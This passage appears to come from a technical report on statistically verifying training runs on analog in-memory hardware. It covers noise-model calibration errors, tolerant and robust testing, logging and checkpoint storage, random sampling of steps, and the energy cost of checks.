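These figures assume a million weights and updates 15 times as large as the noise. In the earlier example with rare pulses, where the typical update was about 0.09 times the noise, a 1% error in every step would shift the result of the directed test by less than one standard deviation. Weak updates are harder to check, but checking them doesn't require as accurate a calibration.

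### How good the published calibrations are

The best-supported model in IBM's kit is the one for inference on phase-change memory. Rasch and colleagues report that its noise strengths and their change over time come from an array of a million devices. If those devices were independent, sampling error in the estimated spread would be about 0.07%, small enough even for the sum-of-squares test.

But this model describes writing a finished network onto a chip and reading it later. It doesn't cover training pulses, for which the kit has a separate phase-change preset based on other published measurements. The inference model also differs slightly from experiment in the first 1,000 seconds after programming. That matters little if the chip will run the same network for months, but in training the chip reads its weights again soon after each change, so a verifier would care most about those first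 1,000 seconds.

The kit's model for CMO-ReRAM, a newer kind of resistive memory with a layer of conductive metal oxide (CMO) in each cell, is based on far fewer devices. According to IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model*, the model's programming noise and drift come from measurements that Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) published in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*. Their array had 32 devices, in eight rows and four columns. IBM fitted the drift at a single conductance of 50 microsiemens because the drift in those measurements did not depend on the stored value.

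Falcone and colleagues also tested the same array for training. They sent each device identical pulses in batches of 400, first in one direction and then in the other, followed by 500 pulses that alternated up and down. They never corrected a device between pulses. The number of states, which is a device's conductance range divided by its average step, averaged 22 and ranged from 16 to 33. The noise-to-signal ratio, which is the standard deviation of a step divided by the average step, was 90%. If the steps follow a normal distribution, about 13% of the pulses move the conductance the wrong way.

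The researchers trained the networks in simulation, using the AGAD algorithm in IBM's kit. They fitted normal distributions to the measured parameters and drew new virtual devices from them. The larger network had 235,000 weights, over 7,000 for every device measured. It recognized handwritten digits with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for ordinary digital training.

Measuring 32 devices gives the spread of a population only to within about 13%. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% below the measured spread to 33% above it. This uncertainty matters most to a verifier who doesn't know how individual cells behave and has to rely on the population. If the verifier allows for a 13% error in the standard deviation, it will also accept shifts of just over half a standard deviation in every weight.

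As with the simulated resistive array discussed earlier, the network's accuracy is a weak check on the noise figure. When Falcone and colleagues cut the simulated noise-to-signal ratio from 90% to 20%, accuracy rose by less than 0.7 percentage points.

### Disagreements of about 10%

Two teams can use the same kind of chip model and still disagree about the noise. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) tried to reproduce the simulated phase-change noise that Büchel and colleagues had used for two language models in 2025. At the nominal noise level, Phi-3-mini scored 77.9% on a set of benchmarks, compared with the published 76.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 40.7%, compared with 38.5%. Their simulated noise was therefore too mild. The only way they found to match the published results was to raise the standard deviation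 of the programming noise by 10%, which brought the scores to 76.5% and 38.2%.

The 10% is a rough estimate. At the higher noise level, scores varied between random seeds with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.5 points. The two teams' scores for the noise-free models also differed slightly, so some other difference in the set-up may account for part of the gap. Still, both teams worked in software from published descriptions, and software results should be easier to reproduce than measurements on a physical chip.

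IBM's presets contain a similar discrepancy. IBM fitted ReRamES and ReRamSB to the same measurements (ReRamSB more loosely), but the write noise in weight units is 11% higher in ReRamSB (0.112) than in ReRamES (0.101). IBM also adjusted the weight range of ReRamArrayOM to run from −1 to 1. Comments in the code give bounds of −0.6192 and 1.4839, apparently the original values. With an upper bound of 1.4839 instead of 1, the soft-bounds formula would make the average upward step from a weight of 0.5 about a third larger.

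*ASSERT* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) validated its noise model more directly, using chips that store weights in flash memory. It fitted the model to several hundred measured multiplications at each operating point and compared the predicted errors with measurements from 100 physical chips. The agreement was excellent by the usual standards, with an R² of 0.993 (1 would be perfect). The paper also reports a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0198 between the measured and modelled error distributions (0 would mean they were identical). If both distributions were normal and differed only in width, this divergence would mean the modelled standard deviation was off by about 14%.

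| Disagreement | Size, in standard deviation of the noise | Effect on the sum of squares, a million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by Karfakis and Gupta | 10% | 150 standard deviations |
| Write noise in two presets for the same data | 11% | 160 |
| Sampling error with 32 devices | 13% | 200 |
| Flash-memory model of Feng and colleagues, if the width is wrong | 14% | 210 |

The last column assumes that the component in question supplies all the noise in the update. A model error of 0.22% would be enough to make half of honest updates fail, so these models are about 50 times too inaccurate for an exact sum-of-squares test. They would be accurate enough for many directed tests, provided they predict the average changes correctly.

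### Errors that cells share

Average changes are hard to predict when cells influence one another. In a crossbar, the resistance of the wires lowers the voltage that reaches each cell, and the size of this drop depends on which other cells are carrying current. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated a column of 512 cells in full circuit detail and built a faster model of it. Adding the voltage drop improved the fast model's agreement with the detailed simulation more than any other effect they added.

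The voltage drop can be calculated from the inputs and the weights, so a verifier who treated it as extra random noise would get both the averages and the scatter wrong. Luquin and colleagues found a related problem when preparing networks for analog chips. Fine-tuning with simple Gaussian noise made the networks resilient to read noise and converter rounding, but was less effective against the voltage drop.

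Measuring cells one at a time can also give the wrong values. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025) measured the current from each row of a 16 × 16 array of floating-gate cells separately, then activated two rows together. The combined current was lower than the sum of the separate currents, and the gap was largest for the rows closest together. They traced this to capacitive coupling between neighbouring lines, part of which the standard design software had wrongly treated as negligible. A model that included the coupling and the voltage drop doubled the signal-to-error ratio of their weight measurements. A verifier who calibrated each cell in isolation would miss these effects in a chip that uses all its rows at once.

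Sometimes a single software setting causes the shared error. To represent negative weights, CMO-ReRAM arrays subtract a reference from each column's output. By default, IBM's kit subtracts a fixed ideal value, but the conductance of real cells falls slightly on average after programming, which shifts every column's output. Karfakis and Gupta simulated an image classifier five days after programming. Its accuracy was 24.8% with reference cells that aged along with the weights and 0.1% with the fixed reference, compared with about 84.5% for the digital original.

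Random fluctuations that all the cells share are just as damaging to a directed test. A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of residuals would be too small to detect in any one pair. Over a million cells, though, it raises the standard deviation of a directed total aligned with the fluctuation from 1 to about 10, and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 38%. In the molecular cells, a common fluctuation of 0.07% in the step size would be enough to do this, and it would hardly change the sum of squares.

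Temperature is one possible cause, but published figures for its effect on the training step are scarce. Falcone and colleagues measured their array at room temperature. They cite earlier work on similar devices where stored values drifted by less than 4% over 72 hours at 85 °C. That bound is good for a memory but far too loose for a directed test, and it applies to stored values rather than step sizes.

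The noise in a device changes within minutes of programming. When Falcone and colleagues programmed their devices to precise conductance levels, the scatter around each level was below 0.1 microsiemens at first and 0.6 after ten minutes. After an hour, the average conductance had fallen by 0.7 microsiemens. A verifier who read a checkpoint ten minutes after it was written, but used the scatter measured at writing, would underestimate the variance by a factor of at least 36. This is another reason to require timestamps in the prover's log.

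### Tolerant testing

In what statisticians call tolerant testing, the tester chooses two distances, ε<sub>0</sub> and ε<sub>1</sub>. The test should accept if the true distribution lies within ε<sub>0</sub> of the model and reject if it lies at least ε<sub>1</sub> away. Either result is acceptable if the distribution lies between those distances.

*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) takes its main example from particle physics, where the problem closely resembles the verifier's. Physicists compare collider data with a simulator of known physics, and the simulator depends on approximations and on parameters estimated from past experiments. A mismatch may be a discovery or an error in the simulator, so physicists try to allow for a set of plausible simulator errors before announcing a discovery.

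Tolerating some error in the model can greatly increase the amount of data a test needs. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers repeated draws from an unknown distribution over *n* possible outcomes. Testing whether the distribution exactly equals a given model takes a number of draws proportional to √*n*. If the test must also accept every distribution within half the rejection distance, the number is proportional to *n*/log *n*. For a million outcomes, these are about 1,000 and 72,000 draws, ignoring constant factors. The tolerant test needs more draws because it has to estimate how far the distribution is from the model, while the exact test only needs evidence that they differ. A very small tolerance, up to about 1/√*n*, requires no extra draws.

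An analog update is a single draw with a million dimensions, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply if the verifier pools all the residuals into a histogram. With 100 bins, a tolerance of 0.025 and a rejection distance of 0.05, the formula gives about 4,000 residuals for an exact test and at most about 14,000 for a tolerant one, again ignoring constants. The verifier has a million residuals, which is enough for a tolerant check of the overall shape of the noise. However, a histogram doesn't record which cells moved, and the directed tests depend on that information.

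The theory of normal distributions fits the verifier's problem better. Each residual is a normal variable, and an error in the model or a deviation by the prover shifts its mean. If the scatter is known exactly, the verifier can tolerate errors in the means without many more draws. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (2022) shows that an exact test needs a number of draws proportional to √*d*/α², where *d* is the number of dimensions and α is the total shift to detect. *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows that, apart from the extra draws needed for its privacy guarantees, the same order of draws is enough to tolerate any shift up to α/2. However, a prover can hide any deviation that fits within the tolerance. If the scatter is also uncertain, the lower limit of 0.22 calculated above still applies.

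A test's tolerance also depends on how the errors are distributed. Kania and colleagues show that the sum of squares is unusually fragile when tolerance is defined by the sum of the absolute errors. A simple alternative, the sum of the absolute residuals, tolerates far larger errors and is just as good, up to a constant factor, when the model is exact. They differ because squaring gives a few large errors most of the influence.

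In the earlier example of a million molecular cells, about 19 stuck cells could make an honest update fail the sum-of-squares test. With absolute values it takes about 130, because each stuck cell adds about 14 to a total whose standard deviation is about 600. Both tests have a detection limit of about 0.09 for a uniform shift. Absolute values do not help when the scatter is wrong, since noise that is 1% too large still moves the total by 13 standard deviations.

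### Faulty cells and robust tests

Some real arrays have far more than 130 faulty cells per million, and the ReRamArrayOM preset leaves out the 13.5% of cells that were faulty in the array it is based on. In an example under this preset, a million cells should each receive four pulses, the total scatter is 54% of the intended change, and the verifier knows every working cell's step size. If 13.5% of the cells are stuck, the sum of squares rises by about 230 standard deviations. A directed test for the learning rate shifts by about 250 standard deviations, as if the prover had cut the rate by 13.5%. If only 0.2% of the cells were stuck, more than half of honest updates would still fail the sum-of-squares test.

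The classic remedy is to limit the influence of any one observation. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Huber introduced it in 1965 for data in which a small fraction may come from any distribution. His test clips each observation's likelihood ratio to a fixed range. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains why this works. Among all the distributions that the assumed errors could produce, one pair is the hardest to tell apart, and the best test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for that pair, whose ratio always stays between two fixed limits.

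If the suspected deviation shifts every cell by the same small amount, clipping the ratio amounts to clipping the residuals. Clipping at 1.345 standard deviations, a common choice in robust statistics, raises the smallest detectable shift by less than 3%. It also reduces the influence of a stuck cell with a residual of −15 to about a tenth. But clipping can't make the test reliable when 13.5% of the cells fall short in the same direction.

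Huber's theory suits a verifier with one specific alternative in mind. Kania and colleagues point out that it does not cover tolerant testing, where the alternatives can differ from the model in any direction.

Deliberate errors are harder to handle than accidental ones. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies a tester who receives many vectors, some of which an adversary has replaced. A single corrupted vector can fool the simplest test, even after the tester has removed obvious outliers. With a million dimensions and a total shift of 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that the tester needs about 4,000 vectors if none are corrupted, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 5% are corrupted, the tester needs about 8,600 when the adversary must act before seeing the data and 40,000 when it can act afterwards. A verifier with one update can't use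 these formulas directly, but a prover sees the chip's result before submitting it, and so resembles the adversary that acts after seeing the data.

### Working with an imperfect model

The most direct response to all these problems is to calibrate each chip separately. Collecting enough data would not be difficult. If the verifier could send 100 test pulses to each of a million molecular cells, with a variation of 8.9% per pulse, it would know the average step to within 0.001%, ignoring read noise. That is better than the 0.007% that the learning-rate test needs. Each cell's step would still be uncertain by about 0.9%, which would raise the sum of squares by 13 standard deviations, but the verifier would know the size of this uncertainty and could add it to the predicted variance.

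Knowing the step size to within 0.001% helps only if the chip keeps it constant to that accuracy until the prover performs the training step, and the figures on ageing suggest that it won't. Calibrating immediately before and after the training step would reduce the problem, and so would calibrating under the same conditions, as Feng and colleagues did for each operating point. Calibration can also identify faulty cells so that the test can exclude them. Excluding 13.5% of the cells would raise a directed test's detection limit by only about 7%. Both sides would have to agree on the list of excluded cells beforehand, because the prover could otherwise declare a cell faulty whenever its weight looked suspicious.

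A second approach is to estimate the noise from the update itself. The verifier divides the directed total by the observed scatter of the residuals instead of the predicted scatter. With a million weights, this estimate is accurate to about 0.07%, so the model no longer needs to predict the noise level, but unusual scatter no longer counts as evidence. As a compromise, the verifier can accept any noise level within an agreed range. If the range extends to 10% above the model's prediction, a deviation without a known pattern can reach 0.46 standard deviations per weight and still pass.

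The third approach is to test only quantities that the likely errors do not affect. For example, a verifier might search for one missing example in a batch of 256, using the molecular cells. If the gradients are equal in size and uncorrelated, the missing example's pattern has a correlation of 1/16 with the whole update. A 1% error in every step size then shifts the test result by about 9 standard deviations, which would cause a false accusation. The verifier can prevent this by subtracting the part of the test pattern proportional to the whole expected update. A uniform error in step size then has no effect, and the test loses only 0.2% of its sensitivity.

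The same method works for other errors with a known shape, such as a constant offset or a difference between upward and downward steps. But removing a pattern from the comparison also hides any deviation with the same pattern. For example, after removing the effect of a common step size, the verifier can't detect a changed learning rate from the weights and has to look for it by recomputing the logged pulses.

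## From one update to a whole training run

The tests described so far check only one update, but a training run has thousands or more. The largest run that Wu and colleagues simulated had 5,028. Checking a whole run requires the prover to save enough data from each step for the verifier to test it. The verifier also has to choose which steps to test and how to combine the results.

### What the prover has to record

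*Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) lists three sources of randomness in its simulations: the shuffling of the data, the initial weights and the noise of the analog hardware. Software makes the random choices about data and initial weights, so the prover can record them exactly, usually as a seed. The prover can do the same for the pulse trains if a digital generator produces them. In the scheme from *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023), the chip draws a random number for every row and every column in every time slot. For a 512 × 512 array and 31 slots, this takes about 32,000 draws per training example. One seed can reproduce all the draws from a digital generator, but a chip that took its random bits from a physical source would have to log about 4 kilobytes per example for each array.

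| Record | Can the verifier recompute it? |
|---|---|
| Batch, its order and all seeds | Yes, once the prover has declared them |
| Converter readings from the forward and backward passes | No, only test whether they are plausible |
| Gradient, optimizer state and digital buffers | Yes, from the readings and the previous digital state |
| Weights before and after the step | No, and the saved values contain read noise |
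| Auxiliary analog arrays | No, and the saved values contain read noise |

Tiki-Taka and its successors need the most records. Besides the gradient array A and the digital matrix H described earlier, TTv2 has an analog reference array, R. Each cell of R stores the conductance at which the matching cell of A responds equally to upward and downward pulses, and the chip reads the difference between A and R one column at a time. When an entry of H passes a threshold, the matching cell of the main array, W, receives a single pulse and the entry returns to zero. The prover therefore has to save A, R, W, H and the counters that determine which column to read next. AGAD replaces R with running averages of the readings, which the verifier also needs. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) describes the first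 version of AGAD on physical resistive memory.

If the prover logs every reading of A, the verifier can recompute H and every pulse sent to W with ordinary arithmetic. The verifier then needs statistics only to test whether A and W responded plausibly to their pulses and whether the readings fit the saved arrays.

A simulated checkpoint is easier to save than a real one because no physical chip can export the hidden parameters of its cells. The aihwkit code stores each simulated cell's hidden parameters, along with the weights, the learning rate and any extra state, such as counters, that an algorithm needs to continue. But the code drops the extra state without warning if the user loads the checkpoint into a different type of tile, so a careless verifier could restart the simulation with the wrong counters and blame the prover for the mismatch.

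### Why mixed precision is easier to check

Mixed-precision training keeps its gradient, optimizer and buffer in digital memory, so a verifier with the logged inputs and errors can recompute every pulse count exactly. The verifier needs a statistical test only for the cells' response to those pulses.

However, the inputs and errors come from noisy analog multiplications, so the verifier also has to test whether they fit the declared data and saved weights. Otherwise, the prover could invent readings that produce any gradient it wants.

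In the 123.6-million-parameter model of Wu and colleagues, the analog layers in each of the 12 blocks return 16 × 768 readings per token (a word or part of a word) over the two passes. With 491,520 tokens per update and 9-bit converters, and without counting the output layer, the log would take about 82 gigabytes per update and about 410 terabytes for the whole run. One copy of the weights takes half a gigabyte.

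An analog prover can't save a few checkpoints and regenerate everything else on request, as a digital prover can, because a second run would give different readings. To limit storage, the prover can publish a fingerprint of each step's log as soon as the step ends. The verifier then announces whether it wants that step, and the prover deletes the log if not. Alternatively, the prover could save only the summed gradient, which takes half a gigabyte per update, but the verifier would then have to compare it with a gradient computed digitally from imperfectly known weights.

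### Reading the weights

By default, aihwkit returns a tile's exact weights. IBM's *aihwkit.simulator.tiles.periphery module* warns that this is not realistic, and testing a verification scheme this way would leave out the readout error. The realistic alternative sends random vectors through the tile, ten per input line by default, and estimates the weights from the noisy outputs by least squares.

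With the typical noise settings given earlier, each output of a 512 × 512 tile has an error of about 0.27 in weight units when the inputs are standard normal. When 512 weights are estimated from 5,120 vectors, this error is divided by √(5,120 − 512), or 68, so each weight is uncertain by about 0.004. A measured change in a weight is the difference between two readings and includes the error from both, so it is uncertain by about 0.0056.

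| Preset | Average step | Readout error of a change, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReRamArrayOM | 0.0949 | 0.06 |
| EcRam | 0.002 | 2.8 |
| EcRamMO | 0.000282 | 20 |

The electrochemical cells trained the best models in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, but the small steps that help them train also make their updates the hardest to verify. Using 100 times as many vectors would cut the error to a tenth if the noise were independent between readings. However, IBM attributes the read noise of its CMO-ReRAM cells to 1/f noise, which includes slow fluctuations, and to random telegraph noise, in which a cell jumps between levels. Readings taken in quick succession therefore share part of the error.

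Published figures for the same cells allow a rough comparison of read noise and pulse variation in physical units. Falcone and colleagues cite read noise of 0.2% to 2% of the conductance, which is 0.1 to 1 microsiemens at 50 microsiemens. If 22 states cover the range from 10 to 90 microsiemens, the average step is 3.6 microsiemens, and a random variation of 90% in that step is 3.3 microsiemens. The combined error of two readings is 0.14 to 1.4 microsiemens, so for a cell that received a pulse, the pulse variation is larger than the readout error.

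Most cells receive no pulse in a typical step, though. In the earlier example with 0.01 expected pulses per cell, the average change is 0.036 microsiemens, between 4 and 39 times smaller than the readout error. A verifier with a million such cells and no pulse log could detect a learning-rate increase as small as 7.3% if readings were perfect, 7.6% with the lower read noise, and 22% with the higher. Conductance also falls by an average of 0.7 microsiemens in the first hour after programming, about 20 times the average change, so the verifier has to take both readings the same length of time after the last pulse.

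The time the readout takes, relative to a training step, depends on the batch size. In a layer with 768 inputs, using ten vectors per input line takes 7,680 multiplications, less than 1% of the roughly 983,000 that the layer performs for one batch in the language-model run. For a small network trained on batches of 256 images, reading a 512-input array would take ten times as many multiplications as the training step.

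With mixed precision and a large batch, a separate readout may be unnecessary. Every token in a batch passes through the same weights, so the logged inputs and outputs already provide 640 vectors per input line. The verifier could estimate the starting weights from one batch and the final weights from the next. Real inputs are correlated, which would leave some combinations of weights poorly measured. But this method is faster, and the prover gets no warning that the verifier will check a particular step, because it takes no special reading beforehand.

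### How far apart to place checkpoints

Reading the weights less often reduces the influence of read noise. Suppose the verifier has the gradients for 100 consecutive steps but reads the weights only at the start and end. If the updates keep the same direction, the expected change grows 100-fold. The pulse variation grows tenfold, and the read noise stays the same. In the example with the higher read noise, the detectable increase in the learning rate falls from 22% to 0.8%.

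This works only if the verifier has a log of what the chip was supposed to do at every step between checkpoints. Without that log, it has to simulate the whole interval from the first checkpoint, and the simulated run soon diverges from the real one. As Wu and colleagues point out, each gradient depends on the conductances left by previous writes. Noise in one step therefore changes the expected result of the next.

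A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose every step adds one unit of fresh noise and multiplies the existing error by a constant *a*. After *m* steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of

√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a<sup>2(m−1)</sup>)

Training shrinks errors in some directions (*a* below 1) and enlarges them in others. The table compares the accumulated noise after 100 steps with how large a deviation of size 1 in the first step has become by then.

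| Change in an existing error per step | Accumulated noise | Remaining deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1% | 6.6 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Stays the same | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Grows by 1% | 18 | 2.7 | 0.15 |

Testing the step alone would give a ratio of 1, so the 100-step test is 7 to 18 times less sensitive to this deviation. After 1,000 steps, almost none of the deviation remains in the shrinking direction. In the growing direction, the noise reaches about 150,000 units. By then the simple model no longer applies, and the simulated runs have little in common.

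Over long intervals, the verifier also can't multiply the cells' probabilities together, as it can for a single step. An error in one cell changes the gradients of many others, so the final weights are no longer independent. For a million weights, the verifier would have to estimate about 500 billion correlations.

Shorter intervals between checkpoints require more storage. A checkpoint for the mixed-precision run contains the weights, the buffer and two averages kept by the Adam optimizer, and takes up about 2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving one after every step takes about 10 terabytes, compared with 0.1 terabytes for one every 100 steps. The converter readings take 40 times as much space as checkpoints saved after every step, so a prover who keeps full logs saves little storage by checkpointing less often.

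### Choosing steps at random

If the prover altered a fraction *f* of the steps and the verifier checks *k* at random, the chance that at least one altered step is among them is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If the test catches an altered step only with probability *p*, then *p·f* replaces *f*.

| Steps altered | Checks for a 95% chance, perfect test | Checks for a 95% chance, test that catches half |
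|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In a long run, the number of checks needed depends on the fraction of steps altered and hardly at all on the run's length. In a short run, the verifier needs slightly fewer checks if it never checks a step twice. If 5 of the 5,028 steps were altered, about 2,270 checks would be enough, but if only one were altered, the verifier would have to check 95% of the run. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread deviations, such as days of training on undeclared data, but poorly for finding one replaced checkpoint.

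The verifier's choice of which steps to check has to be unpredictable, and the verifier must announce each choice only after the prover has committed to that step's records. A prover who knew the choices in advance could perform those steps honestly and alter the rest.

False alarms accumulate too. At a rate of 0.1% per step, an honest prover has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 checks, and a 95% chance with 2,995 checks. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted rate by the number of checks. To keep the total at 0.1% over 299 checks, each check may raise a false alarm about three times in a million, which moves the threshold from 3.09 to 4.50 standard deviations. The smallest shift detectable with 99% power then rises by 26%, or by 35% for 2,995 checks. Even 1,000 directed tests on each of 299 steps raise it by only half, compared with one test on one step.

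This correction relies on accurate probabilities far out in the tail, where device data are scarce. A noise model can match the scatter of ordinary pulses well and still give a badly wrong probability for a three-in-a-million event.

Alternatively, the verifier can keep the looser threshold and count the failures. If each honest check has a 0.1% chance of failing, about three of the 2,995 checks in an honest run should fail, and ten or more would fail in only about one run in 900. This method allows for a few odd steps but can miss rare tampering. The one-in-900 figure also depends on failures being independent, and a warm afternoon in the data centre might cause many honest steps to fail together.

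### When pooling helps

A deviation too small to detect in one step may become visible over many. If the prover uses a slightly higher learning rate throughout, every directed test shifts in the same direction, while the random noise varies from step to step. Adding the results of *K* independent tests and dividing by √*K* multiplies the shift by √*K*. In the earlier example with rare pulses and no read noise, pooling 100 steps would lower the limit from 5.9% to 0.59%.

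But pooling amplifies errors in the noise model by the same factor. In that example, understating every cell's step size by 1% shifted the single-step test by 0.9 standard deviations, which would rarely matter. After about 11 steps, half of honest provers would fail, and beyond that point more data makes the verifier more confident in a wrong conclusion. Over 100 steps the shift is 9 standard deviations, so the verifier would almost certainly accuse an honest prover.

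Lasting differences between cells cause a similar problem for the sum of squares. Suppose step sizes vary by 30% between cells and the verifier knows only the average. In one step with rare pulses, this adds about 770 to a sum whose standard deviation is 12,500, which is too little to notice. But if 100 updates push each cell in the same direction, and the verifier adds each cell's changes before squaring, the differences raise the sum by about 77,000, and its standard deviation is only 1,900.

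A verifier could use some of the training steps to measure the cells, then test the remaining steps against those measurements. This corrects for lasting differences between cells, but it also hides any deviation that was present throughout the run, because the verifier would mistake it for a property of the chip. Measurements taken before the run avoid this problem, although the cells may have aged since.

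### The cost of simulation

The figure quoted earlier, that simulation takes two to five times as long as digital training, dates from 2021, when Rasch and colleagues measured it on small networks and an older GPU, the V100. More recent papers report running times on a single RTX 3090 of 30 minutes to five hours (*Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*) and one to three hours (*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, 2025). These are absolute times, not ratios to digital training, so they don't replace the older figure.

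The ratio may be worse for large models today, because modern GPUs are much faster at 16 bits than at 32. Wu and colleagues had to run their analog simulations at 32-bit precision because that part of aihwkit did not support the 16-bit format they used for the digital comparison.

Faster simulators exist, but they save time by leaving out what a verifier needs. *AIHWKIT-Lightning*, which is designed to prepare networks for analog inference, reports training up to 3.7 times faster than with other toolkits. *XBTorch* (Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ten times faster than the base kit for large language models. AIHWKIT-Lightning adds weight noise only in the forward pass and, according to *XBTorch*, approximates update noise at a higher level instead of simulating each device. XBTorch itself applies a device model to every update, but it saves time by keeping no permanent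 record of the array, and a test with known cells would seem to require one.

With mixed precision and a full log, the verifier can save far more computation by repeating only the simulation of the pulses. It recomputes the gradient and the expected readings once, which takes about as much arithmetic as one digital training step. A digital step on the language model takes about 3 million operations per weight because it processes 491,520 tokens. Even if simulating one cell's response took 100 operations, 999 repetitions would add only about 3%. When the noise passes through several arrays, the verifier may have to repeat the whole step 999 times, which would still take as much computation as the 2,000 to 5,000 digital steps calculated earlier.

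### What checking does to the energy case

Le Gallo and colleagues cite a 40- to 140-fold energy advantage, and *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions of a 100- to 1,000-fold advantage for training. Neither figure is a measurement of a complete training run. Wu and colleagues did not model their converters' energy use and claim no verified efficiency advantage.

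Suppose the advantage is 100 and the verifier checks 299 steps on GPUs, which gives a 95% chance of sampling at least one altered step if 1% of steps were altered. The table shows the combined energy of training and checking as a multiple of the energy of an equivalent digital run, assuming energy is proportional to computing time.

| Cost of one check | Run of 5,028 steps | Run of 1 million steps |
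|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 digital step | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 digital steps | 119 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 digital steps | 297 | 1.5 |

Checks that need little computation leave most of the saving intact, even in the short training run. Full repeated simulation eliminates the saving in all but very long runs, where it still uses up more than half. The verifier would also have to own a large number of GPUs, which may be a bigger obstacle than the electricity.

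Mixed precision allows the checks that need little compute, but it can save less energy. Computing the gradient takes about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, and this design does it digitally. If that third uses as much energy as it does on a GPU, the total energy saving can't exceed a factor of three, however efficient the arrays are. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) make the same objection about speed in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, and propose algorithms that accumulate the gradient in the array. Those algorithms could save much more energy, but the verifier would have to read additional noisy arrays and run a simulation that needs more compute.

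## How statistical checks have performed on digital hardware

Nobody has run a statistical check on an analog training run, but several groups have built checks for digital hardware that tolerate some noise. That noise is mostly either the deliberate randomness of language models or rounding error, which is far smaller than analog noise. Most of these checks cover inference rather than training.

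### Replaying steps within a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early scheme for checking training. The prover saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the training settings, the list of examples in each batch and fingerprints of the data. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and accepts if the resulting weights lie within a set distance of the prover's. To save computation, the verifier checks only the intervals in which the recorded weights changed most, because forged records tend to contain large jumps.

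The experiments used two image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes of 390 steps through its data. Errors are given as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For the smaller classifier, repeating one step at a time gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave 0.955, almost as far apart as two unrelated models, although both runs had the same starting weights and the same batches. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered this to 0.569, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

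Jia and colleagues attribute this to noise that accumulates from step to step, so they advise checking only short stretches of training. Noise accumulates the same way between analog checkpoints.

Their distance threshold works poorly for analog training. An honest analog update of a million weights lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the ideal one, so the threshold must be at least that large. A prover who calculates the weights on a GPU has no analog noise and can use the whole threshold to deviate from the ideal update. Every weight could then be wrong by one standard deviation, 11 times the shift of 0.088 that the sum of squares detects when the deviation is added to real noise. For the molecular memory cells, one standard deviation is 7% of the intended change. Requiring a minimum amount of scatter would not help, because the total scatter would match that of an honest update.

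The threshold must also be set carefully on digital hardware. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few updates. With a checkpoint after every step, a prover could then skip a step smaller than that average and resubmit the old weights. The verifier would probably never check that step, because the recorded weights would not have changed.

One part of the scheme does test plausibility in the sense needed for analog training. Initial weights are drawn at random from a known distribution, so the verifier uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the submitted values with the claimed one. This prevents a prover from passing off somebody else's trained model as a randomly drawn starting point. The test was sensitive enough to reject, on average, the smaller classifier's weights after seven training steps and the larger one's after one, when both models were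 still barely better than guessing.

A verifier could apply the same test to the residuals of an analog update. With a million residuals and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would reject half of honest updates if the predicted noise were wrong by about two-thirds of a percent. The sum of squares would reject half at an error of only 0.22%, so this test tolerates more error, but published noise models are still far from accurate enough for it.

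Later researchers found ways to forge records that pass distance thresholds like these. Alimoğlu's general explanation is that an attacker can target any rule a challenger can evaluate.

### Tolerances from theory and from measurement

A single distance for the whole model does not account for some operations producing larger rounding errors than others. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a network, such as one matrix multiplication. Anyone who re-runs the model and gets a result outside the tolerance can open a dispute. The two sides divide the network into parts, find the first part whose outputs differ too much and divide that part again, until they reach a single operation whose inputs they agree on. In tests on four models, splitting the network in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's total computation was 0.39 to 1.24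 times that of running the model once.

The first kind of tolerance comes from theory. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic limits the relative error of each basic operation to a constant u, about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> at 32-bit precision. For a sum of *n* terms, errors that all point the same way can reach about

*n* · u · Σ|x<sub>i</sub>|

If the errors are independent and average zero, the total stays below about

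4 · √*n* · u · Σ|x<sub>i</sub>|

with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms, the second limit is 16 times tighter than the first.

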